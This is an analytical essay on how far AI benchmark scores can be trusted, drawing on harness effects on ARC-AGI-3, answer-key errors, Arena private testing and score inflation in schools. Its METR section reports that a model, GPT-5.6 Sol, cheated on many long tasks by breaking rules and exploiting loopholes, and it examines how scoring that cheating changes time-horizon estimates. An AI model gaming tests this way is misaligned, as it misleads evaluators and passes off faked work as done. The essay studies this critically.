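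Hardt accepts even more of the criticism. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the standard complaints about gaming, bias, exploited labour and the advantage of big companies, and says, "All of this is true." He still defends benchmarks because their rankings have held up better than anyone had reason to expect. For example, the models that did best on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, were largely those that did best on the much bigger ImageNet. A ranking that carries over to another dataset isn't merely a product of one committee's choice of pictures.

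But Hardt adds that this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models on three tasks and adds up their places, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses to it on the third. A's places add up to 4 (1, 1 and 2) and B's to 5 (2, 2 and 1), so A leads. Then two weak models are added. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A is now fourth on that task, which raises its total to 6, while B's stays at 5. B now leads because of how the leaderboard combines tasks and which other models it includes, although neither A nor B has answered any item differently.

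Outsiders can use a benchmark to challenge a company only if they have enough access to it. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, private. This helps to prevent contamination, but it also means that outsiders must trust whoever holds the problems. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, that the two organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI did train on them, but it does mean that outsiders were relying, at first unknowingly, on a promise from a company whose models the benchmark tested.

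### Correcting the answer key

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The hardest section now has 43 problems. Errors in an answer key limit the score that correct answers can earn. If 5 of 50 answers in the key were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would score 90%, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

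These corrections are a poor example of institutional power, even though an answer that counted as right in May might count as wrong in July. Epoch AI decides which answer earns a point, but not which answer is mathematically correct. It changed the answer keys because the old ones were wrong, and a rival organisation that checked the proofs should have found the same errors.

Correctness is harder to define in programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests on the new code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and withdrew its support. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. That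 is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that always wrote correct code could in principle score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The two defects may reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that unfairly rejects all other correct solutions.

OpenAI had a good case, but its own models competed on the benchmark. It audited the problems that models tended to fail, where it was likely to find errors that had wrongly lowered models' scores. Tests so lax that they accept broken code would mostly turn up among the problems that models passed. Auditing only failures therefore tends to raise scores, even if the auditors judge every problem fairly. The same bias arises when exam candidates can challenge the answer key, since few of them complain about an undeserved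 point. A neutral auditor would have drawn a random sample from all 500 problems. OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro as well, again after an audit.

### One model with two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day, and neither was a mistake. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with several levels, and the model must figure out how each game works by playing it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000.

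The harnesses differ in what Astra retains as it plays. With the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard rules were too harsh. Its example was an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores had puzzled the company. In one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest that the effect is real and large.

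The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

Which score is right depends on the claim. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing how different models cope with new games when given the same simple aids, and ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. The 99.9% score is more informative for a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own memory features. It may also be better for comparing Astra with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning between moves. Astra has no score without a harness, because it can't play the games without one.

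Comparisons that mix the two scores are misleading. OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW later pointed out the problem. When both models use the standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92. That lead is still very large and is enough to make the case for Astra, but the other 37 points came from a change of rules.

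### How to count cheating

Sometimes the disputed rule concerns the model's conduct. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR uses over 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

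METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. This gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, when METR counted those attempts as successes, and was 71 hours when it left them out.

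An invented example shows how one decision can change the result so much. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves 6 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 8. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, so the time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator drops those attempts, the rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

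Dropping the disputed attempts leaves little evidence about the task lengths that matter most, because Sol cheated on some of the longest and most informative tasks. R&D World gives the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate as 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks are also not a random sample. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, leaving out those attempts makes it look more capable than it is.

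It may be most useful to read the three numbers by asking how Sol would have done without cheating. The estimate of 11.3 hours assumes that it would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the estimate of over 270 hours assumes that it would have solved them all. Its ability without cheating probably lies between the two, though even 11.3 hours could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Counting cheating as failure is clearly right for an employer who wants to delegate work, because faked work is useless to her. Someone who worries about what Sol could do at its best has more reason to look at the higher figures.

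METR had its rule before it tested Sol, so it did not choose the rule to suit the result. It published all three estimates and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. However, METR was not fully independent. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it.

### Thermometers have rules too

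Astra's score can be 62.7% or 99.9%, and Sol's time horizon can be 11 hours or 270. These differences may seem to show that evaluators, rather than models, produce the numbers, and that benchmark scores are social constructions that don't measure anything.

But the same reasoning would rule out thermometers as measuring instruments. On a summer afternoon, a thermometer in direct sunlight might show 38 °C while another in the shade shows 29 °C. Meteorologists had to agree to measure in the shade, with air moving around the instrument, just as ARC Prize had to settle on a harness, but nobody concludes that air temperature is a convention. The word "benchmark" comes from a similar practice. Campolo mentions that nineteenth-century surveyors cut marks into solid structures to record heights above mean sea level. Somebody had to choose mean sea level as the zero point, and a different choice would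 have changed every recorded height but not the hills themselves.

A benchmark score that depends on rules can still measure something, but it is incomplete without those rules, just as a reading of "38 degrees" is incomplete if nobody knows where the thermometer was hanging.

Rules are a normal part of measurement, but for thermometers a good theory also explains why the rules are the right ones. Meteorologists can explain that the thermometer in the sun reads too high because sunlight heats it above the temperature of the surrounding air. They can predict roughly how large the error will be, and different kinds of thermometer agree once all of them are in the shade. Evaluators can guess that a model will play better if it remembers its earlier reasoning, but they have no theory that would have predicted a difference of 37 points, or that predicts what Astra would score in a third harness.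 They also have no independent instrument to check the result against.

Part of a benchmark result is a matter of convention, like a school's pass mark. A committee can decide whether 99.9% counts as the official record, but not which levels Astra solved. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li can accept this division, since they say that benchmarks convey empirical facts about how systems perform. They argue that people choose which facts to collect and how to rank systems by them, and that these choices could have been different.

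### Rules that define and rules that favour

If every score needs rules, the important question is what each rule is for. Some rules specify the construct. For example, allowing a calculator in GSM8K fits a benchmark meant to measure reasoning and not arithmetic, while a test of mental arithmetic would have to forbid calculators. Both rules help some models and hurt others, but one can defend each by explaining what the score is supposed to mean, without mentioning which models would benefit.

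Other rules merely favour one developer's model. No definition of reasoning would justify a developer giving its own model a calculator while denying one to rival models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a subtler version, which other researchers have called rigging. When a field has no agreed way of evaluating a type of model, researchers have an incentive to pick the datasets and measures that favour their own. Each choice may look reasonable by itself, which makes the practice hard to prove.

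Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so the fact that one does is weak evidence against it. It matters more whether the evaluators fixed the rule before they saw the results, as METR did, and whether they applied it to everyone. Evidence from outside the benchmark can also help. If retained reasoning is part of the ability to handle new situations, it should help models with other long, unfamiliar tasks, such as finding a fault in a large program they have never seen. If it helped only in ARC-AGI-3's games, the 99.9% would be weaker evidence of that ability and would more likely reflect something particular to those games.

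A rule that defines one construct can distort the measurement of another. A mathematics benchmark with all its problems in English is a fair enough test of how well a model can help pupils in English schools, but as a test of general mathematical ability it favours developers who trained their models mostly on English text. A sensible rule can become unfair without any change to the items if someone puts a broader label on the score, as developers did when they listed LiveCodeBench under reasoning.

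The Provider Adapter is a borderline case. It relies on features that OpenAI designed, but a contest between complete systems could reasonably allow them if other developers may use their own equivalents. The 99.9% result would then be fair, even if a rival did badly because its memory features were poor. If only Astra had such help, the rival's developer could reasonably ask for the comparison to use 62.7% instead.

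## What happens to scores when rewards depend on them?

A benchmark's rules can treat every developer alike and still give all of them a reason to train for the test. Schools had this problem long before AI companies did. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell described it in what people now call Campbell's law: the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt that number, and the more the number will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

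One of Campbell's examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors to teach struggling pupils, with fees based on how much the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal, and on the practice view they may have had a point, depending on the contract. But the scores no longer showed what the pupils had learned. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers taught in the normal way, for general competence.

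### How to estimate score inflation

Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than the ability the test is meant to measure. Estimating it requires a second test that nobody has prepared for. Suppose pupils average 60 on a familiar test and 60 on a fresh, equivalent one. Three years later, after the familiar test has begun to affect teachers' pay, they average 80 on it and 70 on the fresh one. Scores have risen 20 points on the familiar test and 10 on the fresh one, so (20 − 10)/20, or half of the gain, does not transfer. The other half does, and the reward may have caused some of it.

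Without the starting scores, a researcher couldn't tell whether the final scores of 80 and 70 differed because of inflation or because the fresh test was harder. The pupils might also try less hard on a test that doesn't count.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) dealt with both problems in a large, poor urban US school district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 was the national average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of a ten-month school year.

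| Mathematics test | Year | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, as the district's own test | 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, in its first year | 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, in its fourth year | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, given by the researchers | 1990 | 3.8 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered as everyone got used to Test B. The district's own results suggested that its schools were doing about as well in 1990 as in 1986, but their scores on Test C had fallen by four months over that period. The gap between Test C and Test B was even larger, because Test B's publisher had set the national average more recently, when pupils were scoring higher. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B. Roughly 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, and the median pupil was at the 67th percentile in mathematics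 on Test B but at the 51st on Test C.

To check whether pupils had made little effort on a test that didn't count, Koretz and his colleagues gave another sample a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. The scores were within two percentile points of the official ones. Low effort therefore probably explains little of the gap, although practice from the official test could have hidden some of its effect. The result also suggests that pupils hadn't memorised particular questions, since what they had learned worked on new questions as long as these resembled the ones in Test B.

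A further sample took a test that covered the same content in other formats, such as open-ended questions. These are harder for anyone, so the researchers first calibrated the test in two districts that were under no pressure to raise scores on Test B. Even after this adjustment, pupils did 15 percentile points worse in mathematics than on Test B, and 7 points worse in reading. (The evidence on reading was weaker in general. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C.)

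*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, argues that evidence for score inflation is scarce and that the 1991 study did not name the district or the tests. The criticism is fair, since nobody else can check the results. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. The pressure that inflates scores can therefore also make the inflation hard to study.

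### Texas and the national test

The evidence from Texas is easier to check because it comes from public data. Pupils there had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Nothing comparable depended on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the gains on the two tests in standard deviations because their scales differ.

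Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on NAEP by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. On TAAS, they rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. A gain of 0.15 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 56th, and a gain of 0.49 to the 69th.

Trends in the gap between black and white pupils also differed between the tests. The gap shrank quickly on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time preparing for TAAS. They add that some pupils may have reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would hide part of white pupils' lead even without any special preparation.

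These figures don't directly show what share of the gains was inflated, because TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP a national framework. If Texan pupils had improved mostly in topics that NAEP covers lightly, real improvement would have been hard to see on NAEP. Some improvement did appear there: fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, substantially more than nationwide but less than TAAS scores.

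Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* points out that the paper seemed to contradict another RAND team, which had celebrated the state's progress on NAEP. The two findings could both be true, because rewards can improve teaching and inflate scores in the same state.

### Contamination and fresh items

Contamination is the nearest AI equivalent of what happened in Texarkana, though it is often accidental, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the web. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that easy items are more likely than hard ones to end up in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less widely.

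To check for contamination, a developer can search its training data for the benchmark's items. Outsiders usually can't, but they can give a model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, it has almost certainly seen the item, but a model that fails this test may still have learned the answer. Contamination still affects leading models, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

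The older method is to create new test items and compare scores on them with scores on the original items. Researchers did this for GSM8K, with a set called GSM1k, and for ImageNet.

Testing with new questions of the same kind can miss score inflation. In the school study, the parallel form revealed almost no inflation, even though pupils in the district did far worse on a different test of the same subject. If a model does as well on fresh items as on the old ones, it probably hasn't memorised the answers, but it may have had training that helps only with that type of question.

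### Training for the Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, might seem to avoid these problems, because its items come from the public. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a strength π, such that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A is twice as strong as B, it should win two votes out of three. The site publishes these strengths as points, on a scale where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

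Some questions repeat from month to month. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that, in a large sample of single questions, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer who has one month's questions can therefore anticipate some of the next month's.

To see how much training on Arena data could help, they trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the Arena, with a language model as the judge. The copy trained with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the copy with 30% Arena data and 49.9% for the copy with 70%. Scores on MMLU, the broad exam-style benchmark, did not improve with more Arena data, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

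This is an experiment, so in one respect it is stronger than the school studies, which had to infer the effect of preparation from test results. But LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is not the Arena, since it has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues justify using ArenaHard by its 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model that has just had special training, which is the problem they are investigating.

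The flat MMLU score also doesn't prove that the Arena gain reflected no real improvement, because the model might have learned to write clearer answers, which a multiple-choice test like MMLU can't detect. A better second test would use open-ended questions from people who don't visit the Arena. It would play the same role as the calibrated test in the school study, and models without the special training would need to take it too, to show whether its questions were simply harder.

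Developers can also enter a specially prepared version of a model. In April, Willison (2025) quoted the site's operators as saying that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then added the version that the public could download. Adding the public version is an obvious and easy check, but somebody has to notice that the two versions differ.

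### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that the Arena let developers test several versions of an unreleased model privately and withhold the scores of any they decided not to release. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested this way from January to March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score contains some luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of the same model, and each copy's score has a standard error of 11 points. On average, the highest score will be about two standard errors, or 22 points, above the model's true level.

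Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was within the expected error. But the selection effect comes from this error, so the reply isn't evidence against the effect.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this to shrink to zero as new votes arrive. If the 50 versions were identical, a gain of 11 points would imply a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with that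 many votes. The two copies had standard errors roughly twice as large, presumably because they had fewer votes.

Versions also differ in quality, and LMArena says a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. It should, but a version may lead because it was lucky, because it suits the people who vote on the Arena, or because it is better in general. New votes after the release will remove the effect of luck, but they can't show whether the model merely suits the voters, because a model that pleases them will keep winning. A developer could check this by comparing the chosen version with the rejected ones on other tests, but outsiders don't have the rejected versions.

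The two sides also dispute whether the contest was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that private testing was open to every developer. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

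Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several private versions of a model. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, and it requires developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. These are sensible responses to lucky scores and special versions. But Arena still shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models, so developers who test often can also learn more about what the site's visitors ask.

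### When rankings survive

If every score is inflated by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Hardt defends benchmarks mainly because their rankings have held up, as they did when models were tested on the rebuilt ImageNet.

Even the gains on ImageNet were real, because scores dropped less for better models. To use invented figures that follow this pattern, an older model might have scored 70% on the original pictures and 57% on the new ones, and a newer model 80% and 69%. A gain of 10 points on the original set then goes with a gain of 12 on the new one, whereas in the example of the pupils half of the gain disappeared. Evidently, years of competition on the same test set don't have to produce score inflation of the kind seen in schools.

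School rankings were less stable. In the 1991 study, the worst-affected school scored more than three years lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, while five of the 36 schools did slightly better on Test C. Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texan schools. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics correlated at 0.46 with another mathematics test. Among school averages, the correlation was 0.02, although the other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. With only 20 schools, the true correlation for school averages could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Still, a school's TAAS average seems to have depended on something the other tests didn't measure, and differences in preparation are an obvious candidate.

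Schools prepared to very different degrees. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so they are probably more like the schools than like the ImageNet researchers. Suppose model A would score 70% on fresh items and model B 72%. If preparation adds 10 points to A's published score and 3 to B's, A will lead by 80% to 75%.

Arena rankings can also go wrong because the questions change over time, unlike the rules of chess, where ratings use similar mathematics. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation of four models by Singh and colleagues, model B beat model D 90% of the time on the kind of task that was common early on, but only 20% of the time on the kind that was common later. When the researchers removed D halfway through, the final order of the four models changed, because D's record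 came almost entirely from the earlier tasks.

### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models improve, even without cheating or special preparation. If every leading model scores 98% or 99%, the benchmark is saturated, and the remaining differences may be due to luck or to errors in the answer key. According to Esposito and Zhang, models reached a superhuman score on SuperGLUE within 18 months of its introduction.

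Their paper treats validity as something that competition and progress use up. It writes a model's score as

score = quality + bias + noise/B

where B is the benchmark's validity. When B is low, the noise has more influence and the score says less about the model's quality. To find B, they add up what each item contributes:

item's contribution = weight × φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

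Capability means the capability of the leading models. The function φ is largest when the item's difficulty matches this capability, because items that all models pass or all models fail can't distinguish between them. In the Rasch model, for example, the information from an item is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25 for an item that a model gets right half the time and less than 0.05 for one that it gets right 95% of the time. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and increases as developers or their models learn to predict the item.

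Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy items, 30 medium ones and 10 hard ones, all with the same weight and no exposure. An item contributes 1 if it matches the leading models' capability, 0.5 if it is one level away and 0.1 if it is two levels away. B, the sum of these contributions, is 60 + 15 + 1 = 76 when the leading models are at the easy level and 6 + 15 + 10 = 31 when they reach the hard level. The variance due to noise is proportional to 1/B², so it becomes about six times as large. If the hard items also have an exposure of 0.5, which halves their contribution, B falls to 26 and the variance is about eight and a half times the original.

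The formula explains well why an old benchmark stops separating the best models, but "validity" is a misleading name for B, which measures how well the items discriminate. A test can discriminate very well while measuring the wrong thing, and a saturated test of school arithmetic may still be good evidence that all the leading models can do school arithmetic. Contamination doesn't always reduce discrimination. If one developer's model has seen the items and another's hasn't, the items will separate the two models very clearly, but because of that exposure rather than ability. Esposito and Zhang partly cover this case by also including contamination in the bias term, but raising B doesn't reduce that bias.

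They also expect the cost of new items to rise faster and faster, because only a few experts can write questions that are hard for the best models. This assumption of the formal model applies best to exam-style questions. Burnell and colleagues propose including tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, which suggests that writing some difficult items may not require rare expertise.

Their argument about who will pay seems stronger. Suppose a renewed benchmark would be worth £1 million to everyone who relies on AI scores and would cost £200,000 to produce. A producer that could collect only a tenth of that value, or £100,000, would lose money. Producers will therefore tend to renew benchmarks less often than would be best for everyone, unless governments or other funders make up the difference.

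### Secret items, new items and outside examiners

Keeping items secret, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath, stops outsiders from checking the answer key. The items also become less secret with use, because an evaluator testing a model that runs on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models can collect every question the Arena sends them. An evaluator can ask a developer to delete the questions, but has to trust that it will. The evaluator can also ask for the model itself in order to run the test elsewhere, but many companies would refuse.

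Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the items private and making the procedures public. A benchmark's operator could, for instance, publish who wrote the items, who checked them, who paid for the work and how often each company has taken the test. It could also release items once it stops using them. Outsiders would then find errors in the answer key, though perhaps too late for a developer whose model had lost points because of them.

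Replacing test items regularly limits the damage when they leak. Texas used a new version of TAAS every year and released the old questions to the public, but the gains still looked much larger than on NAEP. Klein and colleagues point out that each version closely resembled the last, so pupils could practise for the format even though they had never seen the questions. Changing the format too would make such practice less useful, but it would also make it harder to tell whether this year's 75% is better than last year's 70%. Some old items would have to stay in the test to connect the two scales, and those would be the most likely to leak.

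Independent administration makes it harder for developers to choose favourable settings, enter special versions or hide bad results. NAEP's procedures are a useful example. Somebody other than the schools selects the participants, trained outsiders give the test, and each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover much more of the subject. The drawback is that NAEP takes place only in some years and gives no results for individual pupils or schools. These limits would be less of a problem for an AI evaluator, since a model can answer thousands of questions in a day, but the evaluator still depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

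Klein and colleagues suggest checking high-stakes tests against occasional outside tests, which they call audit testing. NAEP could serve as an audit in Texas because nobody's pay depended on it. An AI audit would be harder to protect, because developers would want to quote a benchmark known for trustworthy scores in their announcements and would soon start preparing for it. Its operator could make preparation less worthwhile by choosing each round's format only after companies have released their models.

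## When does a score justify a prediction or a decision?

Even an uninflated score records only how a model did on a test. People who look it up usually want to predict something, such as whether the model will handle their customers' complaints properly, or decide something, such as whether it needs extra safeguards before release. They can later check the prediction against what the model does. The decision comes last in Kane's chain because it relies on every inference before it.

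### Do economic benchmarks stand apart?

Some benchmarks imitate paid work, so a buyer might expect them to predict a model's usefulness better than science questions do. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) calls them economic benchmarks and asks whether they measure anything a general score misses.

The data came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same harness. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the twelve were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (simulated customer service). Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before starting the analysis.

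For the structural test, Zhu used factor analysis. If the economic benchmarks share something that the other eight lack, they should form their own factor. Like Krakauer, Zhu removed the trend by release date, and counted a factor only if it explained more variance than factors in random data of the same size usually do. Only the general factor passed, with or without the trend removed. The next factor accounted for 0.91 of a total variance of 12 (1 per benchmark), and it needed 1.57 to pass.

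For the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and estimated them from the other eleven. A model's average on the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factor scores used instead of the average explained 81%. The improvement is small but probably real, since the 95% interval for the reduction in squared error (0.019 to 0.055) excludes zero. The predictive test therefore seemed to give a reason to treat the economic benchmarks separately, which the structural test had not.

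For example, a pupil's overall average predicts her French mark fairly well. Separate averages for languages and sciences might predict it slightly better, and a researcher could detect this gain even if the marks didn't show a clear enough pattern to count as two abilities. The rule for counting factors requires stronger evidence than a slightly better prediction, and 96 configurations is a small sample for it.

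Zhu presents the two results as a disagreement, which is a little strong because the tests answer different questions. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. This suggests that one number doesn't capture everything on the leaderboard, but not that the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. To show that, Zhu would have had to hide all four economic benchmarks at once, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks this test. The gain also reversed under decision-tree methods, although these fitted the economic scores worse overall.

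The study still gives buyers a reason to compare models from the same period, as Zhu recommends. Release timing and scale alone explained about 46% of the variance in the economic scores, so a leaderboard of models released many months apart partly reflects which ones are newer. But both tests measure only how well other benchmarks predict GDPval, so how well GDPval predicts performance at anyone's actual work remains open.

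### What a workplace adds to a task

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty, which arises when a worker has to find or negotiate the information, goals or permission that a benchmark normally supplies. In the paper's example, two companies have just merged and an employee in human resources must work out when each person's service began. The arithmetic is trivial, but the handbook may contradict the merger agreement, a consultant may hold one of the facts, some files may be confidential, and there is a deadline.

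They listed six features of organisational work and looked for them in the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks. The examples in this table are invented.

| Feature | Example | Benchmarks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered or conflicting information | Two departments give different figures | 13% |
| Changing conditions | A customer alters the order halfway through | 9% |
| Incentives | A supplier wants a higher price | 8% |
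| Timing | Approval has to arrive before a deadline | 7% |
| Authority | Only a manager may sign | 5% |
| Interdependence | One team needs another team's results | 4% |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) included any of the six features, and about half of those included just one. When a benchmark included authority, it was most often as a written policy that the model had to follow. Four benchmarks required knowledge that colleagues held. GDPval had none of the features, because the model works alone and receives the relevant materials at the start. But the share of benchmarks with at least one feature has risen, from one of the 49 published before 2023 to a third of those published in 2026.

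These counts depend on coding by a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and on what benchmark creators chose to write down. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training and evaluation data and so has an interest in demand for new benchmarks.

If a developer advertises GDPval as a test of whether a model can do a job, the missing features are construct underrepresentation. Its predictions may still be right. If models that do well alone also do well among colleagues, GDPval would rank them correctly for both. The evidence on this is thin. τ²-Bench found that success fell substantially when a model had to guide a user instead of acting alone, which shows that the work became harder but not that it required a different ability. Barres and colleagues suggest keeping the technical task roughly constant while varying the conditions around it. If the models' ranking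 then changed, and their scores didn't just all fall, there would be good reason to measure organisational ability separately.

### From exam questions to patients

The most direct way to find out whether a benchmark predicts performance in real work is to compare benchmark scores with that performance. Medicine suits this comparison because hospitals keep detailed records. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam.

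The researchers selected the questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each one, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten patients whose doctor had written the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They then tested seven models on the questions and on the matched cases. The table shows four of them. Its last column is derived from the others, assuming all the figures cover the same cases, and isn't in the paper.

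| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if MedQA answer right | Real cases, if MedQA answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

If a correct exam answer guaranteed success with similar patients, the fourth column would be near 100%. Alaa and colleagues add that the figures in that column are hardly higher than the models' overall accuracy on real cases, and conclude that correct answers don't strongly predict clinical performance. But overall accuracy already includes the cases where the exam answer was right, so it is fairer to compare the fourth column with the last. For PMY MedLlama, those figures are 45% and about 9%. A correct answer was almost useless as a sign for GPT-4 but useful for some other models, even though they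 still failed on most of the matching patients.

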